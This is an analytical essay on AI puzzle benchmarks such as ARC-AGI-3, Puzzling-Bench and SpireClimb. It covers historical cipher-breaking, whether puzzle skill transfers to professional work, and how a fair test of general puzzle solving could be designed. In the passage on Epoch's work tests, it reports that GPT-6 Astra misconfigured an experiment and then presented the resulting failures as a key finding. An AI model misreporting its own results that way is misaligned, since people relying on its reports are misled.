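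The comparison does favour AI in some ways. A model can consider thousands of possible moves before making one, and only the moves it makes are counted. ARC Prize paid people $5 for each game they finished, with no bonus for using fewer moves, so most had little reason not to press a few buttons and see what happened. Some did restart levels to complete them more efficiently. If everyone had been trying to save moves, they might have set a harder baseline.

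Counting moves also leaves out what a system learned beforehand, which Chollet's own measure of efficiency accounts for. Astra needed little experience of each game, but it started with far more training than any person could get in a lifetime.

### What each harness remembers

GPT-6 Astra got both of its scores on the same set of games. The standard harness shows the model the game and prompts it for a move. Each request includes what the model wrote in its previous visible reply, so the model can leave notes for itself. But the harness doesn't keep the model's private reasoning, the text it produces before it replies.

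OpenAI examined this harness in July and found that it also dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. One frame contains 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell the record could hold only about 42 frames. One game Astra played in September ran past 700 frames.

The provider adapter keeps the private reasoning from one request to the next. It also uses compaction, which replaces a long history with a summary instead of cutting off the beginning. Both are general features of the company's service and don't include hints about the games.

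OpenAI reported that turning on both features raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3% and cut its output to about a sixth. OpenAI uses the same settings in ChatGPT and Codex, and had trained the model to work with its earlier reasoning available. With the official harness, the model had to work out the game again before every move. OpenAI concluded that the harness caused much of the model's apparent confusion.

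ARC Prize had a good reason to distrust harnesses. In an early experiment, it had researchers develop harnesses using three public games, then tested them on the rest of the public set. With a harness from Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0.0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0.0% on another. A harness can contain strategies that people worked out, and a high score then partly measures their skill. *ARC-AGI-3* argues that future AGI won't need "task-specific external handholding", so ARC Prize decided to give every model the same minimal setup.

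But memory isn't a strategy for a particular game, and Chollet accepted the distinction. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* quotes him ruling out harnesses designed for the benchmark but allowing general settings that any customer can use. He said that using different settings for different companies created "a potential parity issue" but was acceptable if ARC Prize reported the settings and the cost.

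Sol and Opus 5 may not have been tested on equal terms. The Decoder reported a dispute over whether ARC Prize had tested Sol through an older type of connection that lacked features Anthropic's already offered. If so, the connection caused some of the gap between Sol's 7.8% and Opus 5's 30.2%.

Since September, ARC Prize has reported both kinds of score and labelled them as measuring different things. It still thinks a future AGI should be able to beat the games with the standard harness.

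The adapter seems the better test of whether AI can learn an unfamiliar game, because it lets a model remember what it was thinking one move earlier. The people tested in San Francisco could do this, and making them forget would not have made the test of their intelligence fairer. The standard harness is more useful for comparing companies, but it favors models that write good notes. The choice between the two can change the ranking. Faisal reports that Claude Fable 5.2 leads GPT-6.2 Astra by eleven points with the standard harness, while GPT-6.2 Astra comes first with adapters, about two points ahead of Claude Fable 5.2.

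GPT-6 Astra's higher score with the adapter didn't come from more computing. Its 99.9% with the adapter cost $18,817, or about $342 a game, while its 62.7% without it cost $26,098, or about $475 a game. Human testers cost ARC Prize about $18 for each game they finished.

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* highlights Astra's score of 96.7% with the adapter and its reasoning effort set to "none". With the standard harness and maximum reasoning, Astra scored 62.7%. TNW concludes that the harness mattered more than the reasoning setting, which is right about these scores. But the harness only stored and summarised the model's own work, so it doesn't follow that the harness solved the games.

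With the standard harness, Astra did better with no private reasoning (35.2%) than with a little (17.5%). This may be because a model without private reasoning does more of its thinking in the visible reply, which the standard harness keeps. ARC Prize hasn't published scores for Astra with retained reasoning and compaction tested separately, so outsiders can't tell how much each one helped.

Much of the early publicity compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, but Astra's score used the adapter and Sol's used the standard harness. TNW admits that it published this comparison too. On the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, which is still about eight times Sol's score from two months earlier.

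### Why the public games don't count

By July, Zeng, Wang and colleagues had reported in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* that models played almost perfectly without any change to their parameters. Their harness, Schema, has a model write the rules of a game as a program, test that program against everything seen so far, and then plan its moves inside the program. It's a sensible method, and Astra's tools for the maze game worked in much the same way.

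However, the 99% isn't comparable with the semi-private scores, because anyone can study the public games before building a harness. To demonstrate the problem, ARC Prize published a program that scores 100% on them just by replaying human moves. When a game scored below 80, Zeng and colleagues also reran it with a second model and kept the better score, while each human tester had one attempt.

OpenAI's 38.3% for Sol also came from the public games. It is good evidence that memory helps, because the same model played the same games with and without memory, but it is much weaker evidence of how well Sol handles unfamiliar games.

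It isn't clear whether the public games are easier than the hidden ones. *ARC-AGI-3* describes them as materially easier, but ARC Prize says in its current testing policy that it expects higher scores on the semi-private games. With the standard harness, Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones, which fits the paper better, but one model's results can't settle the question. Until ARC Prize explains the contradiction, there is no reliable way to estimate a hidden-set score from a public one.

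### The contest

The 2026 contest had a separate competition for ARC-AGI-3, again offline and on limited hardware. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Competition* offered $700,000 to the first eligible entry to score 100%, but nobody claimed it. Tufa Labs, a research group that had also won the first preview contest, came first with 72.56%. According to ARC Prize, it had been leading at the end of June with a small open model that played by writing and running Python code.

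Frieder reached 75.56% on the contest's public leaderboard with an open Qwen model, one graphics card and a nine-hour limit. Each agent tried a few moves at a time to test a hypothesis about the rules. It then saved the rules it had confirmed, the ideas it had ruled out and any code worth reusing in files. These remained available after the model's context window filled up, so this system also depended on giving the model a better memory. Alexis Fox and co-authors won first place for research papers with a related idea, in which a model uses code to search a complete record of its game.

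A contest score in the seventies is impressive for a system that ran on one graphics card and used no commercial service. But the entrants built their systems specifically to play ARC-AGI-3. The paper *ARC-AGI-3* classes that as a form of overfitting, even if the system has never seen the test games. The contest is therefore strong evidence that people can build an efficient player of these games from open models, but weaker evidence that the models themselves are general.

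### Why ARC Prize didn't call it AGI

OpenAI said in its launch announcement for GPT-6 Astra that the model "saturates ARC-AGI-3". ARC Prize agreed that the result was a major milestone but not that it amounted to AGI, because the games have a narrow format and their rules and goals are fixed. The same action in the same situation always has the same result, and every level has a definite end. Mike Knoop, who co-founded ARC Prize with Chollet, wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet".

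These are good reasons. A player who finds a game's rule can rely on it in the next level, but a new manager who has worked out what the staff want may find that they want something else next month. A manager also gets no message when the job is complete. And 55 games on a coloured grid test only a small sample of human skills.

ARC Prize also said in September that it had warned at the launch that saturating the benchmark would not be "proof of achieving AGI". That warning doesn't appear in *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* or in the technical paper. ARC Prize may have given it at the launch event, where Chollet and Sam Altman discussed how to measure intelligence. The paper did say in April that the gap between AI and human-level AGI is "a moving target" and will need new tests as AI improves. That gave some notice that this benchmark wouldn't be the last, but neither document plainly states what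 a perfect score would leave unproven.

Other remarks from the spring suggested otherwise. *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* begins by saying that AGI is here "when a system can learn like a human", then adds, "We do not yet have AGI. This dataset is the receipt." A reader could reasonably have concluded that an AI that learned the games as efficiently as people do would be AGI, or close to it.

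The two positions are compatible. Failing easy games can show that a system isn't AGI even if passing them doesn't show that it is, just as an eye test can rule out a pilot without qualifying one. But the spring statements stressed only what failure would show. The September interpretation would have been easier to trust if ARC Prize had also said in the paper that passing wouldn't show AGI, especially as Chollet had been through the same thing with o3 and the first ARC set less than two years earlier.

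In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) was pleased that the model built symbolic representations of the games, an approach he had long recommended. He thought the key question was how robust this ability was, and he expected many problems with open-ended real-world tasks.

As with the earlier puzzles, it's unclear how much Astra had practised. Even if the test games are kept secret, a developer can train a model on large numbers of invented games in the same style, and ARC Prize's report on Astra doesn't address that possibility.

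Even if Astra had practised heavily, it would still have had to work out the rules and goal of each hidden game, and it usually did so in fewer moves than a person who beat the game. That is a real ability, and no AI had shown it at this level in March. How general it is depends on how different the hidden games were from whatever Astra had practised on, which only OpenAI can know. ARC Prize is already developing ARC-AGI-4.

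## Does skill at one kind of puzzle carry over to others and to real work?

Transfer is the carrying over of ability from one kind of task to another. Deep Blue showed none, and today's language models clearly show some. It is harder to say how much, partly because people confuse two claims. One is that systems that do well on puzzles tend to do well at other things, and the other is that making a system better at puzzles makes it better at other things. The first can be true without the second, just as tall people tend to weigh more than short people but nobody grows taller by gaining weight. Puzzle scores could therefore be a good guide to general ability until developers work on raising the scores directly.

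### The Tower of Hanoi again

In *The Illusion of Thinking* (June 2025), Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple tested reasoning models on increasingly large versions of four old puzzles, including a river crossing and the Tower of Hanoi, which was one of the General Problem Solver's eleven tasks. A tower of *n* discs takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so five discs take 31 and fifteen take 32,767. The models could solve small towers, but beyond a certain size their accuracy fell to zero. Near that size they also began to write less reasoning, though they had room for more. Giving them the procedure for solving the tower didn't help.

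Alex Lawsen replied in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, which lists the model Claude Opus as a co-author. He argued that the largest towers needed more moves than a model could write out in one answer, and that models did well when they could write a program to produce the moves. He also pointed out that some of the river crossings were impossible, because a boat for three can't get six or more pairs across under the puzzle's rules. Lawsen later said he had meant the paper as a joke, and parts of it were wrong, but he was right about the river crossings.

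Neither objection applies to the result that matters most for transfer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could write out all 31 moves for the five-disc Tower of Hanoi, yet it failed a solvable river crossing puzzle that takes only 11. The Apple researchers suggested that the web contains few worked examples of river crossings that size. If so, the model's skill at the Tower of Hanoi was mostly specific to that puzzle.

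Those models are long out of date. Newer ones can write and run programs as they work, as GPT-6 Astra did in one of ARC Prize's mazes, and a program that solves the Tower of Hanoi is only a few lines long. Comparing the two puzzles is still a good way to look for transfer, because the comparison doesn't depend on how large a puzzle the model can solve.

### Many kinds of puzzle at once

Puzzle hunts are team competitions in which the puzzles come without instructions, so most of the work is figuring out what to do. Two benchmarks from 2025, EnigmaEval and PuzzleWorld, used puzzles from these hunts. EnigmaEval has 1,184 puzzles, and the best model solved about 7% of the easier group and none of the harder one. PuzzleWorld has 667, and the best model solved about 14%. Models improved so much over the following year that these scores are useful only as a baseline.

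A more recent test, *Puzzling-Bench* (Sharma, Li and colleagues, 2026), covers a similar variety of puzzles, though most are less elaborate. Its 23,777 puzzles come from Puzzling Stack Exchange, a website where hobbyists set puzzles for each other, and include riddles, ciphers, logic grids, wordplay and recreational mathematics. The person who posts a puzzle knows the answer and marks the correct reply, so the marked replies serve as an answer key.

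Nine models attempted the same 255 text-only puzzles without tools. If an answer didn't exactly match the answer key, another model judged whether it meant the same thing. Three different judges agreed with each other on at least 95% of these verdicts.

| Model | All 255 puzzles | Posted in 2020 or earlier | Posted since May 2026 | Training data ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 74.8% | 76.7% | 66.7% | by April 2026 |
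| Claude Opus 5.5 | 66.1% | 66.7% | 60.7% | June 2026 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 62.9% | 63.6% | 56.0% | by April 2026 |
| Kimi K3 | 60.7% | 63.6% | 53.5% | by April 2026 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 60.0% | 61.3% | 53.6% | by April 2026 |
| Grok 4.7 | 51.1% | 56.5% | 32.0% | June 2026 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49.8% | 54.9% | 36.5% | by April 2026 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 47.8% | 49.7% | 33.9% | June 2026 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 28.3% | 29.6% | 19.6% | by April 2026 |

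Every model did worse on the newest puzzles, perhaps because they are harder. Having memorised older puzzles could also explain the drop, but Grok 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 had two of the three largest drops, and memory should have helped them with the newest puzzles too, since their training data runs to June. There are only 56 of the newest puzzles, so a difference of a few points means little. GPT-6.1 Sol solved two thirds of them, which is hard to explain by memory because people posted them after its training data ended.

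A separate trial with picture puzzles supports the same conclusion. GPT-6.1 Sol solved 28% of them even when the researchers withheld the picture. It was probably using the text rather than memorized answers, because without the picture it did no worse on new puzzles (31.6%) than on old ones (25.5%).

The same system can therefore do riddles, wordplay, logic and mathematics respectably, but its strengths are uneven. GPT-6.1 Sol did best at wordplay, riddles and rhymes, scoring 84% to 86%, whereas logical deduction was the easiest or second-easiest type for all five Claude models. Ciphers were among the three hardest types for eight of the nine models. Some types have as few as 13 puzzles, so these comparisons between types are rough.

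The models also tend to fail on the same puzzles. Among the puzzles that every model completed without a technical error, Claude Opus 5.5 failed 28% overall, but 73% of those that GPT-6.1 Sol got wrong. This overlap would also occur if some puzzles were harder for everyone, so it isn't necessarily a sign of one underlying ability. Nor does it show whether being good at riddles helps with ciphers.

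In that comparison, all nine models failed on the same 17 of the 193 puzzles. Only three of the 17 were riddles, although riddles made up 75 of the full set. Several hide a message in their layout, so the solver has to notice that there is something to decode. Such puzzles are closer to those in a puzzle hunt, and to what people usually mean by "unfamiliar".

The newer Claude Opus 5.5 failed 15 of the 127 puzzles that Opus 4.8 had solved, though most of these failures could be luck. When Sharma and colleagues gave two of the models the same puzzles again, between 9 and 13 results changed in each direction. They also say they haven't established whether their scores reflect general reasoning or skill at puzzles.

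### Ciphers that nobody had solved

An unsolved cipher is a good test because there is no published solution for a model to have memorised. In 1809 one of Napoleon's generals received a coded letter about the positions of French and allied troops, and for over 200 years nobody published a full reading of it. Carter Church, an engineer at a cybersecurity firm, gave GPT-6 Astra a blurry scan of the letter from a 1969 French Army journal. The model transcribed the marks and broke the code in about six hours. The News International's *AI decodes Napoleon's cipher after 217 years in 6 hours* (2026) points out that these skills normally belong to different specialists.

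Church needed to learn "very little" about code-breaking or the period, according to The Straits Times' *‘Mixed feelings’: AI cracks centuries-old ciphers* (2026), an AFP report. He asked Satoshi Tomokiyo, a Japanese patent engineer who keeps an online list of unsolved ciphers, to check the result. Tomokiyo said in October that people had used AI to crack most of the list since mid-September. This is better evidence than Church's letter alone, because people tend to publicise their successes, but Tomokiyo's list already existed and nobody chose its ciphers to suit AI.

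Nobody had trained these models specifically to read Napoleonic ciphers, so this is transfer from general training to a specialist's job. It is less clear how unfamiliar the job was. Church told AFP that AI mostly brings "persistence", and that many ciphers of this kind get no attention because historians have more important problems. A cipher can stay unsolved for two centuries because it is hard or because nobody has spent a few weeks on it. Tomokiyo expects some of the remaining ones to stay unsolved for years because there is less related material for AI to draw on.

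In *Claude Fable Solves a Historical Cipher*, security expert Schneier (2026) sees the same pattern in AI's success at mathematics, and says AI is good at work that involves a lot of searching and testing. His example was a 370-year-old cipher that Claude Fable 5.1 reportedly solved in 44 minutes. Within hours a reader linked to a claimed refutation, so it is safer not to count this example. A short cipher can have several readings that all make sense, in which case the solution can't really be checked.

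Differences in test conditions and in the ciphers themselves may help explain why models struggled with ciphers on Puzzling Stack Exchange while solving dozens of real ones. Sharma and colleagues cut models off after ten minutes and allowed no tools, whereas Church's model ran for hours. A general's clerk used a method the recipient knew, so that the recipient could read the letter. Someone who sets a puzzle for hobbyists may hide the method as well as the message, and a long search helps less when the solver doesn't know what kind of cipher it is.

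### A game and its sequel

Slay the Spire is a commercial strategy game in which the player builds a deck of cards while climbing a tower. In *The Epoch Brief*, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report on SpireClimb, a benchmark based on the game from the research group Epoch AI. The model has to click the right things on a screen and keep playing for long stretches without help. By October, GPT-6 Astra was winning 98% of its runs at the basic difficulty. Six months earlier, the leading models had struggled to win at all.

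The game is nearly a decade old, and people have written a great deal about it, so the researchers also tried its sequel, which came out in 2026.

| Hardest difficulty | GPT-6 Astra wins | Top human players win (estimate) |
|---|---|---|
| Slay the Spire | 17% | 85% |
| Slay the Spire 2 | 35% | 95% |

Astra's higher win rate in the sequel doesn't show that it is better at the newer game, because the sequel's hardest setting is easier. But Astra also did better in the sequel relative to the best human players, even though it knew less about that game. We would expect the opposite if it had been relying on old strategy guides. The sequel shares a lot with the original, so this is transfer between similar games.

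Astra finished nearly all of ARC Prize's games, usually in fewer moves than people needed, but it loses five out of six runs at Slay the Spire's hardest setting. The human comparison groups also differ, since ARC Prize tested members of the public and SpireClimb uses experts. Still, anyone who had predicted Astra's results in a hard strategy game from its ARC score would have been badly wrong.

### Training on puzzles

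None of this shows whether practice at puzzles improves anything else. To find out, researchers have to train a model on puzzles and then test it on something different.

*Pencil Puzzle Bench* (2026) uses grid-based logic puzzles that each have exactly one solution. Software can check each move as well as the final answer. If a move breaks a rule, such as one against adjacent shaded cells, the software identifies the rule and where the error is. A developer can use the same checks to train a model.

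Tian Xie and colleagues did an early experiment of this kind in *Logic-RL* (2025), using puzzles about an island where knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie. Suppose Ann says Bob is a knave, and Bob says they are both knights. If Bob were a knight, Ann would be one too, but her statement would then be false. So Bob is a knave and Ann is a knight. After training on 5,000 such puzzles, a model with 7 billion parameters improved its score by 125% on AIME, a hard mathematics competition for American school students, and by 38% on AMC, an easier one. These gains are relative, and a small model solves few AIME problems to begin with, so it would still fail most of them after more than doubling its score. *Enigmata* (2025), from the Chinese company ByteDance, reports that adding 36 kinds of puzzles to the training of a much larger model also improved its results in mathematics and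 science.

The puzzles may have taught the models to reason in careful steps, but a model can also improve for reasons unrelated to what the training was meant to teach. In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Rulin Shao and colleagues trained a mathematical version of Alibaba's Qwen model and rewarded its answers at random. Its score on a set of competition problems rose by 21 points, compared with 29 when they rewarded correct answers. Models from other families mostly gained little or nothing from the random rewards. Training seems to have brought out something Qwen could already do. The model in *Logic-RL* was also a Qwen model, so before crediting the knights-and-knaves puzzles for its improvement, we would want to know how much it would have gained from random rewards.

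A competition mathematics problem is itself a puzzle, so these experiments support transfer from some puzzles to others rather than to a distant subject. They didn't measure whether training a model on knights and knaves puzzles makes it better at writing reports.

### Practice and talent in people

Psychologists have studied the same question in people for over a century. Charles Spearman proposed a general factor, or g, in 1904 after comparing schoolchildren's results in different subjects. People who are good at abstract puzzles tend to have larger vocabularies and better memories, and they learn new jobs somewhat faster.

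Adrian Owen and colleagues (2010) had 11,430 people train on brain-training games for six weeks. The volunteers got better at the games they practised, but the researchers found no evidence of improvement on other tests, even closely related ones. A puzzle score can therefore be a much better guide to the other abilities of someone who has never seen that kind of puzzle than of someone who has practised it for months.

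Even without practice, the link between general mental ability and job performance is weaker than people often assume. Paul Sackett and colleagues (2022) estimated the correlation at about 0.31, well below the older standard estimate of 0.51. At that level, general mental ability accounts for about a tenth of the variation in job performance.

AI models resemble the person who has practised for months, since their developers can generate millions of puzzles for them to practise on. The experiments with mathematics suggest that they may still gain more from practice than people do.

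### One number for a model

A general factor is a single number for each person or model that predicts much of their performance on many different tests. Researchers find it by making a table with a row for each model and a column for each test. If the models that do well on one test tend to do well on the others, one number per model can summarize much of the table.

In some collections of AI models, a single general factor accounts for most of the differences in scores across tests. David Ilić (2023) analysed 1,232 language models and found that this factor accounted for 85% of the differences, far more than in people. But Ryan Burnell and colleagues (2023) looked at 29 models on 27 tasks and found that three factors, for reasoning, comprehension and basic language modelling, described the results better than one.

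The general factor could reflect developers' resources rather than anything like intelligence. Developers who can afford a bigger model can usually also afford more data and more careful training, and all of these raise scores on nearly every test. These differences alone will produce a strong general factor in a collection that runs from tiny models to enormous ones, even if improving one skill in a given model does nothing for its others. Ilić found a correlation of 0.49 between the factor and model size.

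The range of models matters too, as some invented scores show:

| Model | Puzzles | Work |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 5 |
| B | 40 | 30 |
| C | 88 | 60 |
| D | 90 | 50 |
| E | 92 | 55 |

Across all five models, the correlation between puzzle scores and work performance is 0.98. Among the best three it is −0.5, and the model with the lowest puzzle score performs best at work. So puzzle scores could reliably separate strong models from weak ones and still not help someone choose among the best.

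Epoch AI's Capabilities Index is a practical version of the single number, since it combines results from many benchmarks. When GPT-6 Astra came out, it led the index with 166, two points ahead of Claude Fable 5.1. But Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* splits the index by subject. Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics but scored 164 in software engineering, where Fable scored 167. A software company that chose by the overall score would therefore have picked the model that scored lower in software engineering.

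### Work at Epoch AI

Epoch AI has also tested models on its own staff's work. In October it gave six models 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design. Mantell and Stewart say each model got about as much context as a new employee, plus its own workspace and Google account. The models had one attempt at each task and no human help.

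Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, each meeting on average 65% of the requirements Epoch would apply to an employee. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) still counts this as a failure, because Epoch would have rejected every piece of work or sent it back, and somebody would have had to find the mistakes first. The requirements a model meets may also be the easy ones.

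While running a small experiment on other models, Astra set their limit on text too low, so 22% of the runs couldn't return any answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. Astra had written programs to compare its predictions with what happened in ARC Prize's games, but here it didn't check something much simpler. A player with a wrong idea about a game's rules soon discovers the mistake because the next move doesn't work, whereas a research report provides no such feedback.

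In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) repeated the exercise in November with newer models, and again none of the six met the employee standard on any task. Yet Claude Fable 5.2 had just set a record of 174 on the Capabilities Index (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*), and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied with it. Despite that near tie, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% on Epoch's tasks, 17 points behind Fable 5.2.

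The November result slightly understates what AI can do. Epoch had already dropped one task, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable one on the first try, and its staff now leave part of that job to AI. If a test drops tasks once AI masters them, only tasks that AI hasn't mastered will remain. The tasks also come from one small research organisation, whose staff decided what counted as good enough. But they were evidently willing to hand over work when AI did it well, and the gap between two models with nearly equal index scores doesn't depend on where Epoch set the standard.

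Other tests of professional work give different rankings. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) introduced a benchmark from the analyst firm SemiAnalysis that covers eleven fields, including law, chip design and biology. The best model scored 12% at the launch in early November. The benchmark is meant to be hard and deliberately leaves out fields such as government and insurance, so the figure doesn't mean that AI can do 12% of the economy's work. By the end of the month GPT-6.2 Astra was in the lead, though *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) calls it bad at software engineering. SemiAnalysis therefore ranks GPT-6.2 Astra ahead of Fable 5.2, while Epoch ranks it well behind. Even within professional work, it seems, a model can be good at some kinds of task and bad at others.

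AI systems have improved at both puzzles and paid work, but their gains on puzzles were a poor guide to how much their work would improve. In 2025 the best agent on the Remote Labor Index, which tests AI on freelance projects, completed 2.5% of the projects to a standard a client would accept. Scale AI found that 45.6% of the failed submissions weren't of professional quality, and 35.7% were incomplete or malformed, with truncated videos or empty folders. By 2026 the best system had reached 15.8%. Over roughly the same period, the best scores on ARC-AGI-2 rose from under a quarter of the puzzles to nearly all of them.

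### What a puzzle score can support

A high score from a system built to solve one family of puzzles, such as one of the small networks trained on ARC, is almost no evidence of how well it would do at anything else.

If a broadly trained model does well on several families of puzzles, including puzzles written after its training, it will probably do well on other puzzles with checkable answers and on some technical work of the same kind. The ciphers are the best example, because the models solved problems that specialists cared about and had not solved. Such a model is also likely to be more useful at work than one that fails nearly all the same puzzles.

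A buyer can't use scores near the top to determine which of two leading models will do a job better, or whether either will do it well enough to work unsupervised. The models in Epoch's tests were better at coding and data analysis, where the task was clearly defined, than at designing an experiment or deciding which result mattered. Puzzles leave out most of that second kind of work because the person who sets a puzzle has already chosen the question.

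## What would a convincing demonstration of general puzzle solving require?

No published test has established that one AI system can solve new puzzles from many families. Each ARC set uses a single format. The puzzles from Puzzling Stack Exchange were more varied, but most were old enough that their answers could have been in the models' training data. Most of the faults in these earlier tests have fairly simple remedies, which can guide the design of a better one.

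### A claim made in advance

Whoever runs the test should publish the claim before giving the system any puzzles. The claim has to include the system and its settings, where the puzzles will come from, and a score that would count as failure. Otherwise people can decide what a result means after they have seen it. Jensen Huang, for instance, announced the arrival of AGI twice in six months without saying what had changed.

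Conditions can be stated in advance. Marcus (2022) drafted a $100,000 bet challenging Elon Musk's claims about the future of AI, under which a system had to meet at least three of five conditions to count as AGI.

A claim of general puzzle solving should state the test settings, because they can change the score as much as they did for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize published Astra's scores at all six levels of reasoning effort with both harnesses, but a company that ran twelve trials privately could choose to publish only the best score.

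Picking the best of many attempts also rewards luck. Suppose a weak system has a 5% chance of passing a test by luck. Over 20 independent attempts, its chance of passing at least once is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. According to Faisal, teams submitted 98,208 entries to the two ARC contests in 2026, so some leaderboard scores were probably a little lucky. The testers should set the number of attempts beforehand and report every attempt.

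### Many families by many authors

Intelligence tests for people contain many questions but few kinds of question. *IQ tests are not for machines, yet* (Dowe and Hernández-Orallo, 2012) discusses a program that exploited this. Most of the questions its programmers had seen came in a small number of formats, such as filling in a missing number or finding letters that complete two words, so the program needed methods only for those formats. This approach takes much more work when a test has many kinds of question, and it fails if the programmers can't find out what those kinds are.

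The puzzle families should also come from many people. Chollet made the first ARC set himself, and a single studio made all the ARC-AGI-3 games. Every designer has habits, and a system that has learned them would lose that advantage on somebody else's puzzles. A hundred people who each invented one family without seeing the others' work would share fewer habits. None of them should work for the system's developer or take its money.

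The puzzle writers should start only after the developer has finished the system, because nobody can train a system on a format that doesn't exist yet. Keeping older puzzles secret prevents a direct leak, but a developer can still train on public puzzles that closely resemble the secret ones, as seems to have happened with ARC. Even a newly written puzzle may depend on a decades-old idea, so the writers could list the closest older puzzles they know to help readers judge how new each puzzle family is.

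### How many families are enough?

Suppose a system passes all *n* families in a test, and the testers drew those families at random from a much larger collection. If the system would fail a share *p* of the whole collection, its chance of passing all *n* is (1 − *p*)*ⁿ*. The usual way to find an upper limit for *p* with 95% confidence is to set that chance equal to 5%, which gives:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

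For 20 families, the limit is about 14%. A system that fails one family in seven still has roughly a 5% chance of passing all 20, so a perfect result can't rule out a failure rate that high. For 100 families, the limit falls to about 3%. Dividing 3 by the number of families gives nearly the same answers.

| Families tested | Families failed | Highest failure rate not ruled out |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 45% |
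| 20 | 0 | 14% |
| 20 | 1 | 22% |
| 100 | 0 | 3% |
| 100 | 5 | 10% |
| 300 | 0 | 1% |

These limits depend on the number of families, and a test with a great many puzzles may have very few. Imagine a thousand puzzles, with 200 from each of five families. A system that has worked out how to solve one sudoku will probably solve the next, so the second result adds little information. Statisticians account for this by calculating an effective sample size:

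effective size = *N* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

Here *N* is the total number of puzzles, *m* is the number in each family, and ρ (rho) is the correlation between results on two puzzles from the same family. If ρ is 0.5, the thousand puzzles give about as much information as ten independent ones, and so would 2,000 puzzles from the same five families. A system that solved every puzzle would have passed only five families, and it could still fail up to 45% of other families.

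The same formula applies to ARC-AGI-3. GPT-6.2 Astra finished all 55 semi-private games with the provider adapter. If those games were a random sample of what the same studio would make under the same rules, the model might still fail up to about 5% of such games. That is strong evidence about games from that studio, but it doesn't extend to crosswords, because the sample wasn't drawn from a collection that included them.

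### Why nobody can sample all puzzles

To draw a random sample, you need either a list of everything you might draw or a procedure that gives each item a known chance. There is no list of all possible puzzle families, and people can always invent more. The families on an endless list also can't all have the same chance of being drawn, because the chances must add up to 1, and infinitely many equal chances add up to either zero or infinity.

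Most puzzles that a computer generated at random would have no pattern to find, like the shuffled landscapes of the no-free-lunch theorems. Giving simpler puzzles more weight avoids this problem, but the weights then depend on the choice of reference machine, which is the problem Leike and Hutter found in universal intelligence.

It isn't clear what counts as a family of puzzles. Sudoku has many variants, including killer sudoku, in which groups of cells must add up to given totals. If each variant counts separately, a list of a hundred families could be mostly sudoku.

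Testers can still sample from a smaller population. They could find a thousand experienced puzzle setters from different countries and traditions, choose 100 by lottery, and ask each for a new family of puzzles with a checkable answer. If the system passed them all, the 3% limit would apply to families that setters like these would produce under the same instructions. That claim covers much less than "all puzzles", but it is clear, and others could check it by running a second lottery.

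### One system, fully described

An AI company can have one model that is good at ciphers and another that is good at games without having a system that is good at both. The test should therefore use one system throughout. Contests don't usually require this. Frieder entered both ARC contests with the same open model but built a separate pipeline for each. One of the ARC-AGI-3 entries also replaced the model's parameters with a differently trained set after six hours. This was good engineering and a reasonable way to win a contest, but a developer who has to build a new pipeline for each family of puzzles is supplying some of the generality.

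The requirement of "one unchanged system" should only stop the developers from changing anything once they know what the puzzles are. The system could still learn during the test, as people do, and adjusting its own parameters while solving a puzzle would count in its favour under Chollet's definition of intelligence. It could also contain a hundred specialised programs and choose between them, as long as all of them were in place beforehand. They wouldn't count against it if it solved families of puzzles that none of them was made for.

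The testers should also disclose the tools and the harness, which is the software around the model. OpenAI gives the example of an ARC-AGI-3 game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had passed the first level. GPT-5.6 Sol finished all six levels once OpenAI let it keep its earlier reasoning. A reader who saw only one of these results would misjudge either the model or the harness.

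ARC Prize plots each score against its cost per task, which is good practice because enough money can buy a very large number of guesses. Comparing that cost with the cost of people is harder. By ARC Prize's figures, a human tester cost about $12.78 per game attempted, before bonuses. The electricity to power a brain for the duration of an attempt would cost less than a tenth of a cent. Neither figure includes twenty years of upbringing, just as the cost of testing Astra excludes the cost of training it. A report should list the costs it includes so that readers can make the comparison that suits their purpose.

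### People under the same conditions

Greg Kamradt, the president of ARC Prize, told Scientific American in *AI's Achilles Heel* that the average person scored 66% on ARC-AGI-2, although small groups collectively solved every puzzle. An AI that scored 80% would therefore beat the average person but fall short of the group.

A fair comparison would test a broad sample of adults, give them the same information and number of attempts as the system, and publish the full spread of their scores. The people and the system would also need the same tools, which they didn't have when Astra wrote programs to play ARC Prize's games. Giving people a notepad and a computer would be better than taking the system's tools away, since people normally use tools for difficult problems.

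The human results can also set the pass mark. For example, a system could pass a family if it does at least as well as the median person who tried it, including the people who gave up. About half of the testers fall below the median in any one family, so hardly anyone would reach it in all 100. A claim of human-level breadth therefore shouldn't require passing every family, since a system that passed 95 would be broader than nearly everyone who took the test.

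### The worst families

The results should include a score for each puzzle family and show the lowest scores as prominently as the average. An average of 95% could come from a system that scores 95% in every family, or from one that scores 100% in 95 families and zero in the other five. A user of the second system would want to know which five families it fails.

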